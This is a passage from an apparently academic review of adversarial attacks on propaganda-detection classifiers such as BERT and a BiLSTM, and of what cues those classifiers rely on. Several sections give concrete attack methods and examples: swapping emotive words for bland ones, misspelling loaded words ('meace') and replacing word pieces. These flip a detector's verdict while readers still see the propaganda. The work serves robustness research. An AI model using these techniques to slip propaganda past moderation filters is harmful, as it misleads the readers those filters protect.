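The last two columns use the same search, so the difference between them comes from learning. Against BERT, learning raised the share of changed answers by 19 percentage points and cut the number of queries by two thirds.

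None of the 416 test sentences were used to train XARELLO. The researchers also held back 400 other sentences during training, and the number of swaps needed fell about as much on those as on the training sentences. Since training on some sentences helped with others, the classifiers must have weaknesses that recur, such as words that raise or lower the score in many sentences. Some of these weaknesses may be specific to certain topics, because BODEGA drew the training and test sentences from the same fifth of the articles, where the same names and events could recur.

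The query counts, such as the 30 per sentence for BERT, appear to leave out the learning phase. In that phase, XARELLO made five attempts on each of the 2,920 sentences in each of twenty rounds, with one to five swaps per attempt. That comes to between 292,000 and 1.46 million swaps, each of which required the classifier's score.

The 96% for BERT also includes changes in both directions. In a separate run on propaganda sentences that BERT had correctly flagged, XARELLO changed 91% of the answers and needed 53 queries on average. Disguising propaganda that BERT had recognised was therefore somewhat harder than changing its answers in general.

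### Bland words and broken words

Przybyła and colleagues examined 67 sentences from that separate run that XARELLO had altered, changing BERT's answer from "propaganda" to "not propaganda". The published percentages fit a test set of 75 sentences with 68 successes, so the 67 seem to be nearly all of them. Some of their examples follow.

| Type of change | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Bland word for an emotive one | "his aggressive behaviour" | "his own behaviour" |
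| Bland word for an emotive one | "that type of injustice" | "that type of work" |
| Pronoun for an emotive word | "treated as criminals" | "treated as it" |
| Non-word that resembles the original | "menace" | "meace" |
| Non-word that resembles the original | "hypocritically" | "hypoclipically" |
| Non-word that could pass for a rare word | "lives and vocations" | "lives and vassations" |
| Broken word in a broken sentence | "spread and worsen" | "slow and badn" |
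| Missing part of the sentence | "reported on a gaping hole in" | "reported on a in" |

The bland replacements fit the idea that BERT depends on emotive words. XARELLO often replaced a more specific or emotive word with "new" or "big", and sometimes replaced a charged noun with a pronoun. The researchers compare the weaker adjectives to semantic bleaching, in which a word loses much of its meaning. About half of these replacements made the sentence ungrammatical, as when "from the american people" became "from the my us".

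The main finding, however, was that XARELLO relied heavily on replacing pieces of words. BERT splits less common words into several tokens, and XARELLO can replace one and leave the rest. "Badn" presumably arose when it changed the "worse" in "worsen" to "bad" and kept the "n". Some results are obvious nonsense, but others are close enough to the original that a reader might not notice the change. The researchers cite work showing that a word's first and last letters matter most for recognising it, and "hypoclipically" keeps both.

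The non-words may also be evidence that the classifier relies on emotive words. The paper gives four examples that look like the original word, made from "menace", "hypocritically", "blatently" (already misspelled) and "colluded". All four originals are accusatory or alarming. A reader will probably still understand "meace" as "menace", but the classifier receives different tokens and may lose the cue. Misspelling a loaded word could therefore have the same effect on the score as deleting it, even though an annotator would keep the label. The examples are too few to settle this, and "vocations" is not a loaded word.

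Some of the changed answers may have been correct. If "aggressive" was the only example of a propaganda technique in its sentence, the sentence should no longer count as propaganda once the phrase reads "his own behaviour". In the passage with "spread and worsen", doctors warned that something would continue to spread. After the edit, they said it would continue to "slow", which removes most of the reason for fear.

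The analysis also has no counts for most types of change, so it doesn't show whether bland words or broken words were more common. Two features of the method make the examples harder to interpret:

- **Unnecessary swaps.** XARELLO keeps every swap it makes during an attempt, including any that didn't help. A word may have changed in a successful example without affecting the answer. Restoring the original words one at a time would show which ones mattered.
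- **The available substitutes.** BERT proposes words that are likely in the context, and "new" and "big" are likely in many contexts. The preference for them might partly reflect what was on offer, much as TREPAT's euphemisms came from its language model's own habits. Comparing these choices with those of XARELLO before learning would help, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The 67 sentences also come only from BERT, whose altered sentences were rougher than Gemma's. On all 416 sentences, the average semantic score after learning was 0.61 for BERT and 0.75 for Gemma 2B. An analysis of Gemma's examples might have found fewer broken words.

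### Twenty edits with almost no change in meaning

However, BERT-ATTACK changed the BiLSTM's answers mostly with very small edits in the twenty high-scoring propaganda examples that Przybyła and colleagues inspected by hand for BODEGA.

| Difference from the original | Propaganda sentences | Meaning of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymous | 10 | identical in meaning |
| Typographic | 5 | a few characters changed, as in a typo or careless punctuation |
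| Grammatical | 4 | changed syntax, possibly with an error |
| Small change of meaning | 1 | unlikely to affect the label |
| Large change of meaning | 0 | the original label may no longer apply |

In the same analysis, five of the twenty best edits to fact-checking examples and eight of the twenty for rumours changed the meaning substantially. Because the propaganda edits were mild, the researchers concluded that the propaganda classifier appears to rely on stylistic features.

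In one example, the original sentence reports that Puerto Rico's housing secretary put "the number of homes destroyed by the hurricane" at about 70,000. Changing "homes" to "houses" in that phrase changed the classifier's answer. Neither word is emotive, and the rest of the sentence stayed the same, including "destroyed" and a second use of "homes". The paper doesn't give the direction of the change, but any technique in the original is still there after the edit, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

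The other propaganda example criticises two people who "managed to make the problem even worse in their attempt to explain it away". BERT-ATTACK changed "explain" to "explained", which is ungrammatical but doesn't affect the criticism. As with "Despite" and "Given", the attack changed the classifier's answer without changing the most emotive wording, in this case "even worse".

These examples show that the BiLSTM's output can depend on words that aren't loaded, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers chose them for their high BODEGA scores. "Homes" and "houses" differ by two character edits in a sentence of about 200 characters, so the character similarity is 0.99. Replacing "disgraceful" with "new" would change more characters and more of the meaning, so it would score lower even if it changed the output just as effectively. Choosing examples by score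 therefore favours plurals, verb endings and close synonyms over the removal of loaded words.

The selection also makes successful attacks look more faithful than they usually are. The *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* contains three annotators' judgments of 680 altered texts from a 2024 competition based on the BODEGA framework. By majority vote, 318 texts had kept their meaning (47%), 246 had changed it (36%) and 116 made no sense (17%). In the BODEGA sample, at most one edit in twenty changed the meaning at all, although the competition totals are not reported separately for propaganda.

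The BiLSTM was also the weakest of the four classifiers, and a classifier that has learned little about propaganda may well respond to accidental differences between words. The XARELLO examples come from tests on BERT, a better classifier, so they are more relevant to how a competent propaganda detector works, even though the edits are cruder.

### Four explanations

At least four explanations could account for the changed answers:

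- **Loaded words.** The classifier gives high scores to particular emotive words, so removing or misspelling one lowers the score.
- **General style.** Many ordinary features each contribute a little, including function words, sentence structure and the vocabulary typical of certain outlets.
- **Odd tokens.** Rare words and non-words disturb the classifier wherever they occur, because it saw few or no examples of them in training.
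- **Closeness to the threshold.** The original score was already near 0.5, so almost any edit could change the answer.

The sentence "Our spineless mayor must scrap the charge or watch every shop close" shows how their predictions differ. All the edits below keep the false dilemma, so the correct label is always 1.

| Edit | Loaded words | General style | Odd tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spineless" becomes "current" | large effect | small effect | little effect |
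| "shop" becomes "store" | little effect | small effect | little effect |
| "shop" becomes "emporium" | little effect | small effect | large effect |
| the sentence becomes formal but keeps "spineless" | little effect | large effect | little effect |

Closeness to the threshold predicts that the classifier's label will change for sentences with an original probability near 0.5, whatever the edit. It doesn't predict which edit has the largest effect on the score, so it can be true together with any of the other explanations.

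**Loaded words** explain XARELLO's bland replacements well, and evidence from unaltered text also supports this explanation. In *Understanding BERT Performance in Propaganda Analysis*, Hua (2019) gave single words to a BERT propaganda classifier, and "devastating", "cruel" and "vile" scored among the highest. Stähelin and colleagues report false alarms on tweets with words such as "threat" and "bomb". But this explanation can't account for "homes", "explain" or "Despite".

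**General style** can account for those three words, since it allows any word to matter. Research on other tasks supports a version of it based on vocabulary. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* checked which class of Yelp business reviews each word was relatively most common in. When BERT-ATTACK changed the classifier's answer, 75% of the words it removed were most typical of the correct class, compared with 36% of the words it inserted. The attack was in effect replacing words typical of one class with words typical of another. A propaganda classifier could have learned similar associations for "despite" or "homes" from its training articles. This explanation is hard to disprove, however, because nearly any successful swap fits it. Its clearest prediction is that changing the style of the whole sentence should have a large effect even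 if the loaded words stay.

**Odd tokens** would explain XARELLO's non-words. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) found in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* that four kinds of word-swap attack on film reviews also tend to insert uncommon words. In one case, "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" became "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative.

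Rarity alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. A comparison of random and guided swaps by Mozes and colleagues shows why:

| Swaps in IMDB film reviews | How much rarer the new words were | Accuracy afterwards (93.4% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, random WordNet synonyms | about 25 times | 87.3% |
| PWWS, guided by the classifier's score | about 7 times | 41.0% |

The rarity figures are approximate and cover only substitutes that occurred in the training data. The random swaps introduced rarer words but did much less damage. They may also have changed fewer words, which would explain part of the gap. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) compared word swaps made by four automatic attacks and by people. All five kinds of swap introduced words rarer than the originals, and the difference was smallest for people. But successful and unsuccessful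 attempts didn't differ significantly in how much rarer the new words were.

Rare words aren't necessary for a successful attack either. "Houses" is an ordinary word, and BERT-ATTACK had a 93% success rate in the Yelp experiment using mostly common words. The words it removed occurred a median of 4,521 times in the training data, and those it inserted occurred a median of 3,398 times.

However, when Mozes and colleagues replaced rare words in the PWWS examples with more common words of similar meaning, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 75.4%. This suggests that rarity contributed, but the gain could also come from undoing the attack, since the procedure sometimes restored the original word, as it did with "smart" and "sweet".

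**Closeness to the threshold** probably explains some changed answers, but the published examples don't show how many. In the experiments with news topics and Yelp reviews, hiding a random 5% of the tokens in the altered texts restored about 60% of the correct answers. The classifier had received extra training on altered text, so the exact figure may not apply to an ordinary classifier. Hiding so few tokens would usually miss most of the replaced words. With eight replaced words, for example, the chance of hiding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Many altered texts must therefore have been just on the wrong side of the threshold.

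That is weak evidence about the original texts, because an attack normally stops as soon as the answer changes. Even a sentence that started with a 99% probability of propaganda may end up just below 50%. The "Despite" sentence started at nearly 95%, so closeness to the threshold can't explain its change. The paper doesn't give the probabilities for "homes" and "explain".

Counting changed answers can also make a weak cue look stronger than a powerful one. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a better scale for comparing effects because they equal the difference between the classifier's two raw scores. Suppose a swap lowers one sentence from 0.55 to 0.45, and another lowers a different sentence from 0.95 to 0.80:

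| Probability before | Probability after | Fall in log-odds | Answer changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.56 | no |

The second swap had almost four times the effect, but an ordinary success rate would count only the first.

### Comparing two swaps in the same sentence

To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare loaded-word swaps with the ordinary-word control swaps described earlier, using the same sentences for both because some sentences are easier to change than others.

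Replacing loaded words in one set of sentences and ordinary words in another can give misleading results. Suppose a classifier reacts equally to both kinds of word, and any single swap changes its answer for 50% of sentences close to the threshold but only 5% of those far from it. A researcher replaces loaded words in 100 sentences and ordinary words in 100 others. If one group happens to have more sentences close to the threshold, its answers will probably change more often, and the classifier will seem more sensitive to the kind of word replaced in that group.

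| Test | Close to the threshold | Far from the threshold | Expected changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded words replaced | 80 | 20 | 80 × 0.50 + 20 × 0.05 = 41 |
| Ordinary words replaced | 20 | 80 | 20 × 0.50 + 80 × 0.05 = 14 |

The classifier treats both kinds of word alike, although the loaded words seem to matter about three times as much. If the researcher had tried both swaps on every sentence, the expected rates would have been equal.

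Suppose another researcher tests a different classifier on 200 sentences it correctly flagged as propaganda. Each sentence contains a loaded word and a second propaganda technique that doesn't depend on that word. The researcher makes two versions of each sentence, one that replaces the loaded word with a neutral word and one that replaces an ordinary word with a synonym. The correct label for both versions is still "propaganda" because the second technique remains.

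| | Ordinary swap changes the answer | Ordinary swap doesn't change it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loaded swap changes the answer** | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| **Loaded swap doesn't change it** | 6 | 114 | 120 |
| **Total** | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Replacing the loaded word changes 40% of the answers, and replacing an ordinary word changes 15%. For 24 sentences, either swap on its own changes the answer. Their classifications are probably fragile, perhaps because the sentences were close to the threshold. The most informative sentences are the 62 whose answer changes after only one of the swaps. If the classifier treated both kinds of word alike, these should divide about evenly, but 56 change only when the loaded word is replaced and 6 only when the ordinary word is. The probability of such an uneven split by chance is far below one in a million.

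The result would still be ambiguous if the neutral substitutes were unusual words. If "spineless" became "incumbent" and "shop" became "store", the first swap would remove a loaded word but also introduce a word rarer than "store". The two substitutes should therefore be about equally common in the training data, and both sentences should remain grammatical. The researcher should also choose the ordinary word without looking at the classifier's score, because picking the word whose replacement affects the score most would inflate the 15%.

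A third version could test whether unusual words affect the classifier by replacing the same ordinary word with a rare synonym, such as "emporium" for "shop". If that changed 38% of the answers, unusual substitutes could account for most of the apparent effect of ordinary swaps in published attacks. If it changed 16%, rarity would hardly matter. Neither result would rule out an effect of general style. Testing that would require a fourth version that keeps the loaded word but rewrites the rest of the sentence in a different style.

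## Evidence about cues from other sources, other topics and feature analysis

Besides changing the text, as in attack experiments, researchers can look for a classifier's cues by testing it on unaltered text from different sources. A classifier that recognises persuasion techniques should do about as well on an outlet, topic or kind of text missing from its training data. If its score falls sharply, it probably learned cues specific to that data, such as names that one website mentions often. Other studies reduce a text to a few simple features, such as counts of angry words, and measure how much of the classifier's performance remains.

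### How a label becomes tied to an outlet

When every article inherits its label from the outlet that published it, a classifier can succeed by recognising the outlet. Da San Martino and colleagues describe such labels as noisy. The problem goes beyond random noise, though. If the outlet alone decides the label, then

P(propaganda | text) = sum of P(outlet | text) over all the outlets on the propaganda list

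A program that could identify the outlet behind every text would score perfectly on articles from those outlets, even if it couldn't recognise propaganda. Columnists' names, date formats and subjects an outlet often covers would all help the program identify the source.

Labels inherited from an article's outlet can differ greatly from readers' judgments. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) took 500 articles from QProp, which uses such labels. Half came from outlets on the propaganda list. Two trained readers judged each article and, after discussing their differences, agreed that 135 were propaganda and 346 were not. Only 250 articles came from other outlets, so at least 96 of the 346 must have come from outlets on the propaganda list. The readers therefore judged that at least 38% of the articles labelled as propaganda were not propaganda.

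People marked the techniques in the SemEval sentences, so the labels are not directly linked to the source. A weaker link can remain, since most of the articles came from outlets with a reputation for propaganda and some subjects may have more marked sentences than others.

### Outlets that were missing from training

Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues (2019), in *Proppy*, built QProp to find out whether classifiers learn the outlet. It has 51,294 articles, of which 5,737 come from ten propagandistic outlets and the rest from 94 others. The researchers kept the type of classifier fixed (a simple one that adds up weighted features) and varied what it could use:

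- sequences of one to three words;
- character trigrams, meaning every run of three characters, including punctuation;
- counts of words from 18 lists, such as swear words, hedges and strongly subjective words;
- three readability formulas;
- NELA, a set of 130 measures of sentiment, complexity, bias and similar properties.

They first tested on new articles from the same outlets. Then they divided the outlets in two, trained on one half and tested on the other. They also used an older corpus with a separate test on unseen outlets. The table gives F1 for propaganda, and its last row is calculated from the published class sizes.

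| Features | QProp, same outlets | QProp, unseen outlets | Older corpus, unseen outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 0.756 | 0.448 | 0.507 |
| Character trigrams | 0.821 | 0.645 | 0.525 |
| NELA | 0.510 | 0.470 | 0.640 |
| 18 word lists | 0.449 | not in the paper | 0.615 |
| Readability | 0.215 | not in the paper | 0.457 |
| Always answering "propaganda" | 0.202 | 0.205 | 0.400 |

On QProp outlets that were not in the training data, scores fell by 0.31 with word sequences, 0.18 with trigrams and only 0.04 with NELA features. This test also used fewer training articles, which explains some of the loss, but the reduction was the same for all three. When the training data included only one propagandistic outlet, the classifier using word sequences scored 0.028 on the others, far below the score for labelling every article propaganda. Much of what it had learned was evidently specific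 to that outlet.

Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues conclude that style matters more than topic in detecting propaganda. Their result for words supports the part about topic, but the part about style depends on counting character trigrams as style, and trigrams also contain vocabulary. "Disgrace" and "disgraceful" share six trigrams, while a classifier that uses whole words treats them as unrelated. A classifier that uses trigrams may therefore do better on new outlets partly because it recognises emotive words in more of their forms. Features that contain no words did badly, and on QProp readability was hardly better than always answering "propaganda".

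The ranking also changes with the corpus. In a task with four classes (trusted news, satire, hoax and propaganda), word sequences scored highest on unseen outlets, with a macro-F1 of 0.692 against 0.640 for trigrams. In the last column of the table, the 18 word lists beat word sequences by 0.11. A short list of swear words and subjective terms can evidently generalize better than a large vocabulary learned from a few websites.

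### From news to tweets and speeches

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents*, moved classifiers between different kinds of text. Their news sentences had labels from human annotators. The other labels came from the source:

- news articles, labelled by outlet;
- tweets, with 2016 posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency as propaganda and random posts from June 2009 as ordinary;
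- speeches, with Joseph Goebbels and Donald Trump as more propagandistic than Winston Churchill and Barack Obama.

The table shows F1 scores for logistic regression, a simple classifier, using all the researchers' features. The diagonal, where training and test texts come from the same collection, is in italics. The researchers gave each collection equal numbers of both classes, so always answering "propaganda" scores about 0.667.

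| Trained on | News articles | News sentences | Tweets | Speech sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | *0.930* | 0.619 | 0.506 | 0.516 |
| News sentences | 0.674 | *0.677* | 0.466 | 0.467 |
| Tweets | 0.298 | 0.592 | *0.817* | 0.596 |
| Speech sentences | 0.010 | 0.408 | 0.570 | *0.865* |

When classifiers were trained on one source and tested on another, almost every F1 score was below 0.667, the score a classifier would get by flagging everything. The exception, 0.674, came from a classifier that flagged nearly everything, with a recall of 0.980 and a precision of 0.514. A neural network that Wang and colleagues designed for transfer did better on tweets after training on news articles (0.649), but its precision was only 0.532, where guessing would give 0.5. They describe many of these results as reasonably good, which is hard to accept given the 0.667 baseline.

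The drop doesn't prove that the classifiers had learned the wrong thing about propaganda, because the labels mean different things in different collections. A tweet counts as propaganda if a particular organisation posted it, and a sentence from a speech counts if Goebbels spoke it, regardless of its content. The two classes of tweets are also seven years apart, so anything that dates a tweet to the 2016 election predicts its label.

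A later dataset confirms that the tweet labels were a poor guide. For *HQP*, Maarouf, Bär and colleagues (2023) had people label 30,000 English posts about Russia's war against Ukraine. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random propaganda post above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. Three language models fine-tuned on Wang's tweets scored between 0.47 and 0.49 on these posts. After training on the human labels, the same models scored between 0.88 and 0.92. Both classes discuss the same war, so the topic alone can't explain the higher figures.

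A classifier might do well partly by recognising a pro-Russian position, because the guidelines told annotators to count pro-Russian slogans as propaganda. Maarouf and colleagues added 1,000 posts each about anti-Muslim propaganda in India and anti-Uyghur propaganda, and the best model scored 0.78 and 0.82 on them. Since the training data included posts from all three topics, these scores are little evidence of how the model would perform on a new topic.

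### Are the high scores due to easy cases?

The best F1 scores in a 2019 competition were around 0.90. Wang and colleagues argue that these scores give a false impression that the problem is solved, because most of the positive examples were "simple cases of 'loaded language'" with strong cues that don't depend on the topic.

The argument that obvious emotive words make the task easy has some basis, since about a third of the hand-marked spans are loaded language. But Wang and colleagues didn't count the simple cases, and differences between outlets explain their figures at least as well. If emotive words made the task easy, classifiers should have done well on the hand-marked sentences, but the best score there was 0.718, only 0.05 above always answering "propaganda". The score of 0.930 was for whole articles, which were labelled by outlet. Longer texts also give a classifier more to work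 with, so the outlet may not explain the whole gap.

The researchers also removed proper nouns (names of people, places and organisations) and retrained the classifiers. F1 fell from 0.817 to 0.762 on tweets, but only from 0.677 to 0.659 on the hand-marked news sentences. They took the drops as a sign that the classifiers had partly learned topics.

With the names removed, the words that pointed most strongly to propaganda in news sentences included emotive words such as "absolutely", "shocking", "lies", "devastating", "hell" and "ridiculous", and topical words such as "american", "administration", "political" and "autonomous". So even this simple classifier used both kinds of words, much as the attacks on BERT and the BiLSTM changed both "aggressive" and "homes".

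### How far word lists and simple features go

If a classifier only detects emotive vocabulary, a list of emotive words should do nearly as well. No published study appears to have tested a list alone on the SemEval sentences with yes-or-no labels that the attacks used, but three experiments ran similar tests.

Wang and colleagues tested LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as anger and swearing. Logistic regression using only the category counts separated the classes poorly, scoring 0.609 on news sentences, compared with 0.665 using counts of individual words. The categories most indicative of propaganda were, as one would expect, emotion in general, negative emotion, anger, swearing and certainty.

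Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the technique in each marked fragment from only five numbers, which estimated the fragment's overall pleasantness, joy, anger, fear and sadness. It scored 0.523 on the 2020 development set, compared with 0.549 for a version that used BERT's representation of the text and 0.570 for one that used both. Always answering "loaded language" would score about 0.31. The five-number classifier's score is surprisingly high given how weakly those numbers correlated with individual techniques, but the paper doesn't report how much scores varied between runs. The program that produced the numbers had also learned from word sequences, so it was more than a simple word list. BERT was not fine-tuned, unlike in most propaganda classifiers.

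The combined system generally scored higher on techniques that depend on word choice than on those that depend on an argument, with exceptions. On the final test, it scored 0.722 on loaded language and 0.673 on name calling, but 0.063 on causal oversimplification. It scored 0.604 on doubt, which depends on an argument but is also fairly common and has a typical grammatical form.

*Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles* provides evidence about that form. Its classifier had no direct access to the words of a sentence. It used sentiment scores, counts of grammatical structures, the sentence's position and relation to the headline, and a Proppy score for how propagandistic the text seemed. The researchers removed the features one group after another:

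| Features left | F1 |
|---|---|
| All | 0.526 |
| Without position | 0.525 |
| Also without similarity to the headline | 0.518 |
| Also without agreement or disagreement with the headline | 0.509 |
| Also without grammatical structure | 0.469 |
| Also without sentiment (Proppy score only) | 0.438 |

A score learned from outlets' reputations was of little use for finding individual propaganda sentences, since always answering yes would score about 0.4. Grammar added 0.040 and sentiment 0.030, although removing the features in a different order could change these amounts. Sentiment was associated mainly with loaded language, and grammar with doubt. Adding a general-purpose numerical representation of each sentence raised F1 to 0.613, so the wording contained much information that the emotion and grammar scores had missed.

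### What French readers and models noticed

In *Exposing propaganda*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2024) compared the cues that people and models use. They collected articles from five websites that appeared after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and that expert organisations had identified as propaganda outlets. Six annotators, including the experiment's designers, read 48 of these articles in French, mixed with 47 from French newspapers, without seeing the web addresses. They marked each article yes or no on eleven labels, such as "exaggeration", "pejorative", "descriptive" and "propaganda".

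The annotators used ten of the labels at clearly different rates for the two groups. They judged nearly 90% of the newspaper articles descriptive, compared with about 60% of the others. The "propaganda" label was most closely associated with "fake news", "pejorative" and "exaggeration". The last two concern how an article describes its subject, so tone seems to have mattered to the annotators.

The researchers then ran VAGO, a program with a lexicon of vague and subjective words. It gives an article one score for vagueness, one for opinion and one for detail, which compares the number of named people, places and organisations with the number of vague words. The opinion score rose with the readers' "subjective" label (a correlation of 0.38) and fell with "descriptive" (−0.37). The "propaganda" label had correlations of 0.25 with vagueness and 0.17 with opinion, and neither was statistically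 significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A correlation of 0.25 would explain only about 6% of the variation between articles. Subjective words are therefore a better guide to whether readers find an article opinionated than to whether they call it propaganda.

Trained classifiers told the two groups apart more easily. On larger French and English collections, fine-tuned language models were right 99.7% of the time. A method using only individual word frequencies reached 98.5% in English and 96.3% in French. A French model restricted to VAGO scores, sentiment, sentence length and grammar reached 92.1%, compared with about 75% for always answering "propaganda".

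Some of the cues behind these scores have little to do with persuasion. The propaganda sites preferred the spelling "Kiev" and the newspapers "Kyiv". Newspapers used more commas, and the number of punctuation marks was the most useful feature for the grammar-based model. "Lire" (read) was more typical of the newspapers, perhaps because of links inviting people to read another article. The test articles came from the same websites as the training articles, so all of these cues could raise the scores. Faye and colleagues suspect that the nearly perfect scores reflect shallow features.

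People and models overlap most clearly on precise detail. Readers more often found that newspapers described events and cited adequate sources. VAGO's detail score was higher for newspapers in the larger collection, and the word-frequency analysis linked newspapers with days and months such as "jeudi" (Thursday) and "mars" (March). People and models may also overlap on pejorative wording. In one article about Joe Biden, the sentences that a small explainable model weighted most heavily contained exaggerated praise of Vladimir Putin and insults about Biden. However, this is a single chosen example, and the opinion and vagueness scores no longer differed significantly between the two groups in the larger collection.

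### Splits designed to expose shortcuts

The successor study, *Reliable News or Propagandist News* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026), tried to make a classifier depend less on such details. It combined a numerical summary of an article's words with 35 interpretable features: three for genre, nine for topic and 23 for how often each persuasion technique appeared. The researchers trained the classifier on the English articles and tested it in four ways. One test used a random split. The other three used new outlets, mainstream outlets with a different political leaning from those in training, or mainstream outlets with lower credibility ratings.

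They report that the combined model was more robust than one using only the summary of the words, with an average F1 of 0.861. But it never exceeded either the accuracy or the F1 of always answering "propaganda", which would give 79.45% and 0.885 because propaganda made up 79.45% of the test articles.

Accuracy and F1 together reveal how many articles of each kind the model got right. All the published scores fit a test set of 58 propaganda articles and 15 reliable ones, or a multiple of those numbers:

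| Test | Accuracy | F1 | Propaganda articles flagged | Reliable articles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 78.08% | 0.875 | 56 of 58 | 1 of 15 |
| New outlets | 79.45% | 0.884 | 57 of 58 | 1 of 15 |
| Different political leaning | 69.86% | 0.817 | 49 of 58 | 2 of 15 |
| Lower credibility | 79.45% | 0.870 | 50 of 58 | 8 of 15 |

In the first three tests, the model misclassified almost every reliable article as propaganda. It separated the two groups usefully only in the credibility test. The technique features also contributed most to its decisions in that test, according to SHAP, which estimates how far each feature pushed a prediction up or down. This is modest evidence that technique counts can help when the mainstream outlets change.

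The version without the added features gave the same answer to every article in each test. The words did hold information, since the 2024 study had reached 98.5% on these English articles from word frequencies alone. The problem must have been the summary of the words or the way the model learned from it. The comparison therefore can't show that interpretable features are more robust than vocabulary.

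The added features are not independent of vocabulary either, because an automatic classifier counted the techniques and may itself have responded to emotive words. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.237 across nine languages for what is probably the same classifier. Another automatic classifier labelled more than three quarters of the propaganda articles as opinion pieces, so a model could partly be separating opinion from reporting.

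### Propaganda written by language models

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt had three language models write articles from short statements taken from real news. They gave each model one set of instructions for writing one-sided propaganda and another for neutral reporting. They then ran a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large classifier on the articles.

| Writer | Propaganda articles flagged | Neutral articles wrongly flagged |
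|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |

The classifier's training data had the familiar weakness that an article's source largely predicted its label. Of the 485 propaganda articles, 350 came from the hand-marked news corpus, while 346 of the 359 other articles came from QProp. A program that could only tell the two collections apart would have been right about 82% of the time. The classifier's reported F1 of 0.98 is well above what such a program would score, and three people who read 200 of Llama's articles mostly agreed with its answers, so it had clearly learned something that carries over to generated text.

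But either a detector of techniques or a detector of emotive words could have produced the 99% for GPT-4o. The propaganda instructions demanded a passionate tone, and the neutral ones demanded the removal of emotionally charged language, so the two sets of articles differed in emotive wording as well as in other ways.

The classifier wrongly flagged 80 of Llama's neutral articles as propaganda. These contained 2.6 techniques on average, compared with 2.2 in the rest of its neutral articles (p = 0.026). Jose and colleagues suggest that a few extra rhetorical cues can lead the classifier to flag a borderline article. For Mistral, the averages were 2.6 and 2.09, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.37).

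A difference of 0.4 techniques is small, and nobody added or removed a technique to see whether the classifier's output changed. The techniques were also counted by six other classifiers, one per technique, which were trained on some of the same articles as the first classifier. If both the first classifier and these six react to words such as "devastating", their outputs will rise together whether or not an article uses a propaganda technique.

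The researchers' examples show that the counting classifiers react to words. The loaded language classifier flagged a report that raw sugar prices were "languishing at multi-year lows". The flag-waving classifier flagged a message of prayers for "our state" after an earthquake, and the name calling classifier could flag an insult that a reporter was quoting. The doubt classifier mostly picked out questions, which fits the link between doubt and grammar in the earlier feature analysis.

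### When vocabulary is legitimate evidence

A word can be legitimate evidence of a propaganda technique, so not every reaction to a word is a shortcut. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) defines loaded language and name calling by the words a writer chooses. A classifier that flags "our spineless mayor" because of "spineless" is using the same evidence as the annotator.

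This defence applies to the roughly two thirds of marked spans whose techniques depend on word choice. It doesn't apply to "Kiev", the name of an outlet's favourite politician, or a change from "homes" to "houses". Those words can predict a label in one collection, but they aren't part of any technique's definition.

Even for loaded language, the evidence depends on how a word is used. "Lies" was among the strongest signs of propaganda in Wang's news sentences, but it means different things in "the mayor's lies" and "the town lies on a river". A simple word counter counts both uses the same way. A model such as BERT can use the surrounding words to distinguish them, although the sugar-price example shows that fine-tuned models still sometimes fail.

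The comparison with human readers in Jose's study gives some idea of where vocabulary is enough. The readers marked techniques in the same 200 articles, and the researchers compared the counts per article using a form of kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Technique | Classifier's F1 on the news corpus | Agreement, classifier and readers | Agreement between readers |
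|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.80 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.66–0.77 |
| Name calling | 0.84 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.62–0.63 |
| Flag-waving | 0.92 | 0.40–0.49 | 0.62–0.72 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.79 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Exaggeration, minimisation | 0.78 | 0.27–0.60 | 0.56 |
| Doubt | 0.76 | 0.03–0.37 | 0.30–0.46 |

For loaded language, the classifier agreed with the readers about as well as the readers agreed with one another. Flag-waving had the highest F1 on the news corpus, but the classifier agreed with readers much less on the new texts. Phrases such as "our state" may have reliably indicated flag-waving in the original articles but not elsewhere. The classifier did worst on doubt, although the readers also disagreed about it.

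Name calling depends on words as much as loaded language does, yet the classifier matched the readers less well on it. One reason may be that the same insult counts as name calling when the writer aims it at someone but not when the writer quotes it. The figures compare only totals, so a classifier and a reader could each find three cases of loaded language in an article without choosing the same phrases.

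## Whether training on altered text makes classifiers robust

Adversarial training means training a classifier further on altered texts that keep their original labels. On propaganda sentences, a classifier trained this way withstood simple attacks much better than an ordinary BERT, but the two strongest attacks still changed more than 90% of its answers. The method is also especially risky for propaganda detection because altering a sentence may remove the technique it was labelled for.

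### How adversarial training works

The main test comes from CheckThat! 2024, a competition in which six teams attacked three classifiers under the BODEGA rules. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, describe how the organisers trained one of the three. They started from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that learned from much more text, and took four steps:

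1. Train RoBERTa once through the 12,675 labelled propaganda sentences.
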